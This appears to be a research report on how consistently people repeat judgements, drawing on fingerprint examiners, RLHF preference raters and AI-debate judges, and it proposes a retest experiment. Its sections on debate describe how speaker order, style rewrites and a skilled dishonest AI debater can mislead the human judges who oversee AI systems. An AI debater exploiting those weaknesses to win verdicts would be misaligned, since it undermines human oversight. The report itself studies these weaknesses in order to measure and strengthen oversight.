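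Examiners first decided whether the crime-scene mark was good enough to use. If it was, they could identify the finger, exclude it or call the comparison inconclusive. In the table below, "no conclusion" covers inconclusive comparisons and marks that weren't good enough for an identification.

| Truth and first decision | Second: identification | Second: exclusion | Second: no conclusion | Repeated |
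|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identification | 236 | 9 | 20 | 89.1% |
| Same finger, no conclusion | 33 | 15 | 479 | 90.9% |
| Same finger, wrong exclusion | 47 | 68 | 111 | 30.1% |
| Different fingers, exclusion | 0 | 426 | 44 | 90.6% |
| Different fingers, no conclusion | 0 | 47 | 128 | 73.1% |

Agreement was 85.9% for different-finger pairs and 90.3% for same-finger pairs. The 90.3% leaves out wrong exclusions, which Ulery and colleagues oversampled and analysed separately. Wrong exclusions made up 6.3% of the original decisions on same-finger pairs, and including them at that rate lowers agreement to about 86%.

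Complete reversals were rare. Only nine of the 265 correct identifications became exclusions, and no correct exclusion became an identification. Most changes were into or out of "no conclusion". Ulery and colleagues suggest that the quality of the evidence varies continuously, and that examiners change their decisions when a pair is close to the threshold for reaching a conclusion.

Most debate experiments make judges choose an answer even when they can't decide, but the examiners could abstain, and this contributed heavily to their consistency. Leaving aside wrong exclusions, two-thirds of the repeated decisions on same-finger pairs were repeated failures to reach a conclusion. If examiners had tossed a coin each time they reached no conclusion, their expected agreement would have been 83% for different fingers and 64% for the same finger. Real examiners would presumably lean one way on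 some of these pairs, so their forced choices would probably have been more consistent than coin tosses. Still, a figure near 90% is a poor guide to how often people repeat verdicts they are forced to give.

### Which errors came back

The initial test produced six false identifications. Four were retested with the examiners who had made them, and none recurred, but four is too few to support much of a conclusion. The 226 wrong exclusions are more informative. On retest, examiners repeated 68, correctly identified the finger in 47 and reached no conclusion in 111, so most of these errors were not systematic.

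This kind of result can be turned into a flip rate for a two-way verdict. If accuracy, a, is the same on both readings, flips in the two directions balance, so the total is twice the share of verdicts that change from wrong to right. With s as the share of wrong verdicts that the judge repeats, this gives

flip rate = 2 × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Michael and colleagues found that judges of human debates were 84% accurate. If such judges repeated 30% of their errors, as the fingerprint examiners did, they would flip on about 22% of transcripts. However, the 30% figure counts every move to "no conclusion" as an error not repeated, and debate judges don't have that option. Among the examiners who reached a conclusion both times, 59% repeated the error, which would imply a flip rate of about 13%. Both flip rates are hypothetical, because they apply the examiners' repeat rates to debate judges.

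Another examiner would have repeated an estimated 19% of the wrong exclusions, compared with 30% for the original examiner several months later. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the difference to some examiners making far more errors than others, so a replacement chosen at random was likely to be more accurate.

### Predicting which decisions change

Examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was. They repeated 92% of identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. The figures for exclusions were 88% and 70%. This gives some support to the idea that a judge's stated confidence could predict flips. But difficulty ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions an examiner would repeat. An experimenter who rechecked only the verdicts that judges found hard would catch many unstable ones but might miss errors that a judge makes every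 time.

The changes were also concentrated on particular prints. All the examiners initially agreed on whether to make an identification for 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs, and at least one examiner changed that decision on only two of them. At least one examiner changed their decision on 44 of the other 132 pairs. This looks more like a judge who is firm on most items and undecided on a few than one who is slightly unreliable on all of them.

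Most of the inconsistency appeared quickly. When judging whether a mark was good enough for an identification, examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions when they saw the mark again within days and 89.7% after seven months. As in translation ranking, individual inconsistency was large compared with disagreement between people. For prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as with each other.

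### How judging a debate differs

| | Ranking translations | Marking translation errors | Comparing fingerprints | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Up to five versions of one sentence | Short passages of a longer text | Two images | Several rounds of argument |
| Answer | Better, worse or equal | Marked errors, with or without a score | Identification, exclusion or no conclusion | One of two answers, often with a confidence |
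| People | Researchers or crowd workers | Translators, bilinguals or MQM specialists | Professional examiners | Usually people without expertise in the question |
| Correct answer | No agreed answer key | No agreed answer key | Known to the researchers | Known to the researchers |

Length probably makes debate judges less consistent, because there is more to overlook. An ESA rater typically spent 29 seconds on a passage, while a debate judge may have to find one decisive quotation among hundreds of words. But length could also make judges more consistent, because a long debate can repeat its decisive point and people may remember a story's plot better than the ridges of a fingerprint. The evidence from translation is mixed. In 2020, WMT began showing raters the whole document on one screen. Agreement between raters rose for document scores, from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.33 at a tolerance of 15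 points, but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for averages of sentence scores. Grundkiewicz and colleagues compared different texts in the two years, so the screen may not have caused either change.

Judges choosing between two answers have fewer ways to change their minds than judges choosing among three, which should make the flip rate lower in debate than in translation ranking. Fingerprint examiners repeated 89.7% of their decisions about the quality of a mark when the researchers counted two categories, and 84.6% when they counted three. In the comparison with fingerprint examination, the number of options probably matters less than the lack of an "inconclusive" option in debate, which raises the flip rate.

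The gap between researchers and crowd workers in 2013 suggests that lack of expertise raises the flip rate. But debate judges differ from those crowd workers because the debaters are supposed to supply the knowledge the judges lack. A novice who sees a clear refutation may repeat a verdict more reliably than an expert who compares two poor-quality fingerprints.

The flip rate should be lower for questions with a correct answer than for translations, because two careful readings of good evidence should lead to the same conclusion. Whether they do depends on what the judge sees. The fingerprint examiners had to deal with lookalike prints, but nobody was arguing for the wrong answer, as someone always does in a debate. A skilled dishonest debater may leave the judge close to even odds, where small lapses reverse the verdict, or may find an argument that misleads the judge every time, which would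 keep the flip rate low.

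## Repeated ratings of language model outputs

Picking the better of two replies from a language model is similar to judging a debate, since the person reads two pieces of prose written by AI systems and chooses one. Developers collect these choices to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply a rater will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

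Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of picking A, and a difference of 2 in A's favor gives 88%. If the formula describes a single person, it also predicts how often they will repeat a choice on any pair. A rater who picks A 88% of the time should make the same choice both times in 79% of retests. Most preference datasets can't test this because the same rater rarely sees the same pair twice. A repeat costs as much as a new label, and developers presumably expect to learn more from a new pair or a new rater. For example, the two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) have three to five raters per pair.

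### The same choice three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies to each, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. In a planned retest three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 cases (68%).

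Some features of the task should have made it easy to be consistent. The participants were judging replies to their own questions, and an AI system had selected the pairs whose replies differed most in substance. But the participants were divided about whether personal facts improved the replies, so many of the choices may have been close.

The 68% is probably too low for a judge who must choose a side, because participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 original answers favoured one reply, so a switch to "about the same" the second time counted as a change. If all 24 changes were reversals, agreement under a forced choice would be 68%. If all 24 were switches to "about the same", and those participants would otherwise have chosen at random, it would be 84%. In the main sample 18% of judgments were ties, and the same share among the repeats would give about 77%.

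The 68% is also subject to sampling error. If the 75 repeats were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The range is probably wider, because the repeats came from only ten people.

Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked as "much better" and 59% of those they had marked as "slightly better". The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, but it is in the same direction as the fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings. Because of it, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs.

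### Searching old data for repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated ratings in data that other researchers had collected for other purposes. One source was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which about 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see.

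The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicate prompts using a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and kept pairs that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

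| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's inconsistent share | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, and they regard a gap of that size as more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts are normally distributed around zero, ordinary noise will produce one at least that large about 32% of the time.

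In the PRISM column, the median rater's share of inconsistent pairs is 56.4%, almost three times the overall share. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper lists a larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the 0.90 threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median. A single set of pairs could also produce such a gap if the less consistent raters had fewer pairs. For example, if two raters each have three inconsistent pairs out of five and a third has none out of 20, the median is 60% and the overall share is 20%.

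The average gap of 23.7 points also fits the larger set better. Among the 683 pairs, the 547 consistent ones differ by less than 15 points each, so the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by at least about 59 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7.

Each PRISM conversation opened with up to four models answering the same prompt, which allows up to six pairs of replies per conversation and at most 48,066 in total. The larger set has nearly that many pairs, 43,933, which suggests that most of them are different models' answers to the same prompt. If so, raters who scored two answers 15 points apart were preferring one to the other, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to. The 56.4% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often a typical person contradicts themselves.

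### Identical exchanges, different scores

A stricter search of PRISM was the closest thing to a retest in the paper. Ghafouri and colleagues started with the 136 inconsistent pairs and kept the 135 with identical prompts, then the 65 that also had identical replies, and finally the 44 in which the same model had written both replies. So about half of the original 136 pairs had replies that differed and may have deserved different scores. The last step removed 21 pairs that would have been just as informative, since the rater had read the same words both times.

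In the 44 remaining pairs, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated a model's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and 15.

These cases show that large changes happen, but not how often. All 44 were selected for being inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate base rates. Their appendices don't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The 44 could be anywhere from 7% of identical exchanges, if all 547 consistent pairs were identical exchanges, to 100%, if none were.

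The time between the two ratings is also unclear. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies to each message, both from the same model. When the message is a greeting or a thank-you, the model may well produce the same stock reply twice, and the participant then rates two identical texts at once. The person who scored the greeting three times must have seen it in at least two turns, because no turn showed more than two replies from one model. Even then the gap was probably short, since the whole study took 70 minutes on average.

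A rater who sees two identical replies might move one slider and leave the other untouched. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. This is speculation, but the timestamps and the slider's starting position could confirm it or rule it out.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories according to what the rater was judging and how the scores differed:

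| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A model that repeated the prompt word for word, scored 47 and 1 |
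| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The paper presents the link between content and category as evidence for the scheme. The coder classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs involving opinions, values or creative tasks. But the coder classified a pair as a non-attitude largely because it was hard to imagine a preference about such content. The link therefore follows mostly from the method, and the classification can't show what any rater was thinking.

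### Similar prompts that differ in wording

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, for example because it asked about younger children.

Raters scored the two items in an equivalent pair within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The most extreme rater gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to its equivalent.

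That reactor pair may not be equivalent. Its two prompts had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7 across 91 raters. Individual lapses would mostly cancel out in averages of that size, so the raters as a group saw a difference. They may have reacted to irrelevant wording or thought one request was worse. Li and colleagues asked a language model for 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the final set. Two prompts that look like paraphrases may therefore have been written to differ in harm.

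The other two equivalent pairs had almost equal averages. One asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters gave its two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Most people rated both versions close to zero, so their scores could not differ much. The other asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart even though the averages differed by only 1.1 points. This is the best evidence in the study that individuals are inconsistent in ways that cancel out across a group. However, these gaps reflect both reactions to the wording and changes that would have occurred with identical wording.

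The overall figure of 240 inconsistent pairs is harder to defend because it includes 106 cases in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought raters should. The paper's appendix counts these cases as consistent. In 31 cases, or 7.9% of the ratings on non-equivalent pairs, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points lower.

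### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. The measure does not use repeated or near-duplicate prompts.

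This measure can penalise careful judgement. Suppose a theme contains prompts ranging from a mild question to an appalling request. A rater who gives them all about 95 will have a low ratio, provided they give low scores to harmless prompts elsewhere. A rater who gives the mild question 20 and the appalling request 95 will have a higher ratio, although both raters might repeat every one of their scores a month later.

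The same problem could explain why raters with low ratios judged prompts to be more harmful on average (the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65). Raters who put most prompts in a theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the correlation as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

Two of the headline numbers also seem too large. One is the 13.2-point shift that the abstract attributes to filtering out inconsistent raters. That figure is the difference between the ratings of the more and less consistent groups. If the groups are equal halves, removing the less consistent one moves the average by only half that difference, or 6.6 points.

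The verdict changes come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The figure of 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 is 18.7% of 150. Removing only the less consistent half would then change 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%.

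Some of those 17 changes would probably happen even if half the raters were dropped at random, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can change the result of the vote. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the panel would show how many changes are due to inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report one.

### From scores to verdicts

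Even a clean retest of 0–100 scores would not show how often two-way verdicts flip. A harm score that falls from 100 to 70 is inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but the verdict is still harmful because the score stays above 50. A fall from 55 to 45 counts as consistent but reverses the verdict.

The same applies when a rater compares two replies. Suppose that repeated scores for one reply differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The difference between the scores of two replies then has the same amount of noise, and how often the rater changes their choice depends on how far apart the replies usually are:

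| Usual gap between the two replies | Chance of preferring the better one | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63% | 53% |
| 15 points | 84% | 73% |
| 30 points | 98% | 96% |

A debate judge's stated confidence works in the same way, since it changes the verdict only by crossing 50%.

### Noise or no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues use their results to argue that many ratings are not preferences. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, which found that some people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference when asked for it, so their answers depend on how the question is worded. For example, patients told of a 90% survival rate may choose differently from patients told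 of a 10% death rate.

If this is right, researchers should treat different kinds of inconsistency differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and correct faulty instruments. They would use methods that represent diverse values only for raters whose values are stable. They also accept that many choices between clearly better and worse replies probably reflect real preferences.

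A simpler explanation for the inconsistent ratings is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. The second point is weak, because attention also varies with content. Few people will think hard about how to score a reply to "Hello", and someone who doesn't care about the reply may give the same scores as someone who doesn't read it.

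Another argument is that better statistical models of noise can handle the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses a model that multiplies the difference between two replies' scores by a number, β, for the rater's ability. A rater with a β of zero chooses at random. At one illustrative setting, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and under the same assumptions they would repeat only about 59% of their choices. If β can also vary with the type of content, a rater with no view about greetings has a β of zero for greetings.

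Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise scale can't distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording. This is a fair objection to models with a single β, because no value of β can reproduce the ratings of someone who prefers A under one wording and B under another. A model would need to include the wording to do so. They also argue that the noise is biased towards leniency, but this argument depends on the doubtful measure described above.

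Retest agreement alone can't settle the dispute. A rater with no preference agrees with themselves 50% of the time, and a rater who leans 60/40 does so 52% of the time. Reliably telling those rates apart would take about 4,900 repeats. Offering an "unsure" option and checking whether consistency improves when raters have more time or more reason to care would help more.

The dispute matters less for debate than for preference training. A debate judge is supposed to find the right answer, so a judge who can't tell which side is right has failed, whether or not we call their verdict a non-attitude. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, because an inattentive judge needs a reason to concentrate, while a judge who reads carefully and still has no view needs better arguments.

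Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large sets of preferences in which different raters judged the same pairs of replies. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas (which penalise large disagreements more heavily) of 0.268 and 0.389. They examined samples of the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in taste, such as how long a reply should be, rather than to error. But a reader can usually find a sensible reason for preferring either reply, even if the rater would have chosen the other one on another day. Repeated ratings are needed to test this interpretation, because if taste explains the disagreements, the same raters should reliably repeat their own choices.

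Cost is a weak reason not to check raters' consistency. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents per label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000 and gives 100 repeats per rater, enough to estimate an agreement rate of 80% with a standard error of four points. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough, but that would raise the standard error to about nine or ten points, too large to distinguish a fairly reliable rater from an unreliable one.

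## Altered transcripts and the design of a retest

To test whether judges respond to irrelevant features of a debate, an experimenter can show a judge an altered copy of a transcript and see whether the verdict changes. As with swapped speakers, we can't attribute a changed verdict to the alteration until we know how often judges change their verdicts when they see the same transcript again.

The following derivation is original to this report. Say that a judge picks answer A with probability p on the original and q on the altered copy, and that all readings are independent. The two verdicts differ if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A:

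flip rate between original and copy = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two readings of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two readings of the copy with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two rates is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate between the versions leaves

excess = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The algebra is the same as for two judges reading one transcript, with two versions of the transcript in place of the two people.

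Suppose a judge picks a given answer with probability p = 0.9 on the original transcript and q = 0.7 on the altered copy. The judge's answers to the two versions will then differ 34% of the time. Exact repeats will differ 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the copy, an average of 30%, so the alteration adds 4 percentage points, which equals (p − q)². The experiment needs exact repeats of both versions, because repeating only the original would make the alteration appear to add 16 points (34% against 18%), and repeating only the copy would show no sign of an effect (34% against 42%).

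Small shifts in the judge's leaning barely change the flip rate because the formula squares the shift. A shift of 20 percentage points adds 4 points to the flip rate, a shift of 10 adds one point, and a shift of 5 adds a quarter of a point.

Vote totals reveal small shifts better than the flip rate does, since a 10-point shift towards B on every transcript lowers A's share of the vote by 10 points. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, but each still raises the flip rate.

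### Speaker order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, report that speaker order had a large effect on human judges. Each of their 369 judges read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

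However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap could equally reflect a difference in difficulty between the pairs. Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers coded, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the accuser spoke first, and 29% and 51% in the other two. Those last two differ by 22 points despite sharing a speaking order. Even if order had no effect, a random division of the four stories into pairs would put the two easiest in the "culprit first" group one time in six.

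Researchers could settle the question with the same 68 debates, which Liu and colleagues have released. The debaters replied to a fixed summary of the opposing case rather than its actual wording, so swapping the two speeches within each stage should leave the debates coherent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias, towards the second speaker, in an AI judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, and the bias appeared when the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. When several of the same researchers later ran the human experiment with ten scientific topics, they cited this result as a reason to have both sides write at the same time.

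A preference for the second speaker in that format may be rational, because the second speaker gets an extra chance to rebut and the first can't answer the final speech. An experimenter can't test for the preference by swapping the speeches, since replies would then appear before the arguments they answer. Simultaneous speeches avoid this problem. Kenton and colleagues changed only the order of presentation in the same debates and found that AI judges often favoured one position in the order, more so in debate than in other protocols.

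### Style

Liu and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test style. They rewrote one side's later speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or constant references to the opening facts. Judges shifted towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Some of these changes are relevant to the verdict. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and a fallacy is a good reason to doubt an argument. Jargon is the closest to a pure change of wording, and its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8. The researchers kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so an ordinary change of style would probably have a smaller effect.

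Judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of untouched debates, 66.9% of debates where the first speaker's side was rewritten, and 49.7% of debates where the second speaker's side was rewritten. On these raw figures, rewriting helped only the second speaker, which is puzzling. The 8.6-point average does not show this pattern, but the pattern may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged the untouched debates.

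Each judge read a single debate, so the study has no flip rates. If the rewriting moved every judge by 8.6 points on every transcript, the excess under the formula would be 0.086², or about 0.7 points. A retest that measured only flips would almost certainly miss an effect that is clearly statistically significant in the vote totals.

### Errors marked in one text and missed in another

Translation research uses a different kind of altered copy, a second machine translation of the same sentence. The two translations often share a mistake, and a consistent rater should mark it in both. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) counted how often an error that a professional translator had marked in words common to both translations was marked by the same translator in the other. When translators saw one translation at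 a time, they marked the same words in both for 26.8% of errors from Chinese into English and 45.1% from English into German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures were 67.5% and 78.7%.

Ordinary inconsistency could fully explain the low figures that Song and colleagues observed with separate translations, without any influence from the surrounding text. In the retest by Kocmi and colleagues, only 29.3% of the marked errors overlapped with an earlier one, even though the texts were identical. The two studies used different raters and measures, however.

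Side-by-side viewing brought an improvement, but it has a drawback for a retest because a translator who can see both versions can copy a mark from one to the other. Debate judges who saw both copies of a transcript together could likewise match their verdicts, and the experiment would then measure their desire to look consistent.

### Switched choices and memory

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies for each of 20 prompts and to justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

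The 91% overstates how often people were fooled. Two AI raters counted a switch as detected only if the written justification mentioned it, and nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. Nobody chose twice between the same replies, so the study can't show how often people would have changed their minds.

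If people can lose track of a choice within seconds, many judges will presumably have forgotten a verdict by the time of a retest weeks later. Yet some participants who accepted the switched reply wrote justifications that matched the content of their original choice. An earlier reading may therefore still influence a judge who doesn't report recognising the transcript.

Memory can also make an alteration appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a judge has p = q = 0.8, so that the alteration does nothing and the true flip rate is 32% in every comparison. If the judge remembers and repeats the earlier verdict on 25% of exact repeats but only 10% of altered copies, the observed flip rates are 24% and 28.8%. The 4.8-point excess looks like a 22-point shift in the judge's leaning.

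### A proposed experiment

In the experiment proposed here, each judge reads the original version of a transcript twice and the altered copy twice, in four sessions a month apart. The four readings can be arranged in six orders. Using all six equally often ensures that readings of the same version are, on average, as far apart as readings of different versions, and that neither version benefits from coming later.

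A one-month gap between sessions is a compromise. Judges are more likely to remember a transcript after a shorter gap, but a longer one gives them more time to drop out or change in other ways. If 85% of judges return for each later session, only 61% will complete all four. The fingerprint examiners were almost as consistent after seven months as after a few days, which suggests the exact interval might not matter much, but a story is easier to remember than a fingerprint. Randomly assigning a quarter of the judges to sessions three days apart would show how much difference the interval makes.

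Each session would mix ten repeated transcripts with five new ones. After each verdict, the judge would say whether they had read the debate before. The new transcripts show how often judges claim to recognise something they haven't seen. If judges claim to recognise 60% of repeats and 20% of new transcripts, and they guess at the same rate on repeats they don't recognise, they truly recognise about half of the repeats. In the last session, judges could also try to recall their previous verdicts.

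Discarding the recognised transcripts would not remove the effect of memory, because memorable debates may also be the clear ones. The randomly assigned intervals are a better check, and reading times help too. Liu and colleagues made judges open the speeches one by one and wait for a timer set at 600 words per minute, and later excluded 29 people who had read at 400 words per minute or faster. The same timer would stop a judge from skipping a familiar transcript, and a sharp drop in reading time would suggest that the judge remembered it.

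Judges should not learn the right answers until the last session is over, since feedback would give them a reason to change their verdicts. They can still earn a bonus for accuracy if the experimenters pay it then.

The transcripts have to be fixed, which rules out live questioning like that in Carro and colleagues' consultancies. Experimenters could instead record one person's session and show it to other judges. This measures how consistently people judge a finished exchange, but it misses the variation that arises when a live judge asks a revealing question one day and not the next. The flip rate could therefore be higher in a live protocol.

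Each group of judges should see only one kind of alteration, such as swapped speakers or a new layout. Reworded transcripts need to be checked first, because apparent paraphrases can differ in meaning, as some of the PluriHarms prompts may have done. A separate panel could compare each rewrite with the original and reject any that adds, drops or weakens an argument.

The questions should range from easy to misleading, and the experimenters should use pilot votes to sort them. Four stories are too few, as the speaker-order result illustrates. Debates in which most pilot judges choose the wrong answer are especially useful because they show whether individual judges repeat their errors. The results should include a flip rate for each level of difficulty, since the overall rate depends on how many close debates the experiment includes.

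### Confidence ratings

Judges would state a probability for each answer as well as a verdict, because probabilities can reveal an effect too small to change many votes. If a judge's stated probability varies between readings with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 sets of four readings would be enough to detect an average shift of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point shift in the chance of voting for A would take about 500 sets.

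The ratings would also show whether unsure judges change their verdicts more often. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda that calls for tests of small perturbations, lists weighting training signals by raters' confidence as an open question. Weighting would reduce noise if low-confidence verdicts change more often, but it would not correct systematic errors that judges make with high confidence. Such errors may be common. In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

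### How many readings

To estimate a flip rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

or about 250 repeats. This assumes that every repeat is independent, which is untrue if each judge supplies several. With m repeats per judge and a correlation of ρ between the same judge's flips, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At ten repeats per judge and a correlation of 0.05, it rises to about 360.

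Flips also cluster on particular transcripts, as they did on particular fingerprints. If flips on the same transcript have a correlation of 0.1, the number of repeats needed rises to about 440 with 100 transcripts and 650 with 50. The correlations are guesses, which a pilot would have to replace with estimates, but adding transcripts is clearly worthwhile.

Four readings also give a simple estimate of the alteration's effect. A set scores 1 if the judge votes one way on both originals and the other way on both copies, −½ if the judge votes differently on the two originals and differently on the two copies, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates (p − q)². For p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, 7.8% of sets score 1 and 7.6% score −½, so the average score is 0.04.

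The table shows the requirements without adjusting for clustering. The comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the 5% significance level.

| Aim | Required |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 20% flip rate to within 5 points | 250 repeats |
| Estimate a 20% flip rate to within 3 points | 680 repeats |
| Distinguish flip rates of 20% and 30% in two protocols | 290 repeats per protocol |
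| Detect a shift from 0.9 to 0.7 using flips | 470 sets of four readings |
| Detect the same shift using votes, if it always favours the same side | 30 sets |
| Detect a shift from 0.85 to 0.75 using flips | 6,400 sets |
| Detect the same shift using votes, if it always favours the same side | 120 sets |

The main test of an alteration should therefore use votes and specify the direction of the expected shift in advance, for example towards whoever speaks first. Counting flips is a secondary test for large effects that differ in direction between transcripts.

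A reasonable first experiment would have 44 judges finish all four sessions, each with ten repeated transcripts drawn from a pool of 100. That gives 440 exact repeats of the originals and 440 of the copies. With five new transcripts per session, the judges would complete 2,640 readings in total. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a 15-minute session that included a practice round and questionnaires. At $4.50 per reading, the experiment would cost about $12,000, or more with longer debates, excluding platform fees and payments to people who drop out.

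### When a flip is a correction

One objection to the whole approach is that a second reading may be better than the first, as in the Pashkov example. The detective debates suggest how much an overlooked clue can matter. In one story, in which a guest steals a diamond necklace, judges who relied on physical evidence, such as marks left by high heels, were right 29 times out of 34, while those who relied on anything else were right four times out of 16. Many in the second group suspected a colonel because his coat had large pockets.

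Counting the changes in each direction partly answers this. Suppose 50 of 250 repeat judgments flip, 35 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. Accuracy has then risen by 8 percentage points, and the imbalance is about 2.8 standard errors from the equal split expected from noise alone. On the simplest reading, at least 20 of the flips reflect improvement, and the other 30 cancel out, with 15 in each direction.

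If accuracy also rises on the new transcripts, judges have probably become better at judging debates in general. If it rises only on repeated transcripts, rereading the same text has probably helped. Rereading should improve accuracy most between the first and second readings, so flips between the third and fourth would measure noise better, although judges are more likely to remember the transcript by then.

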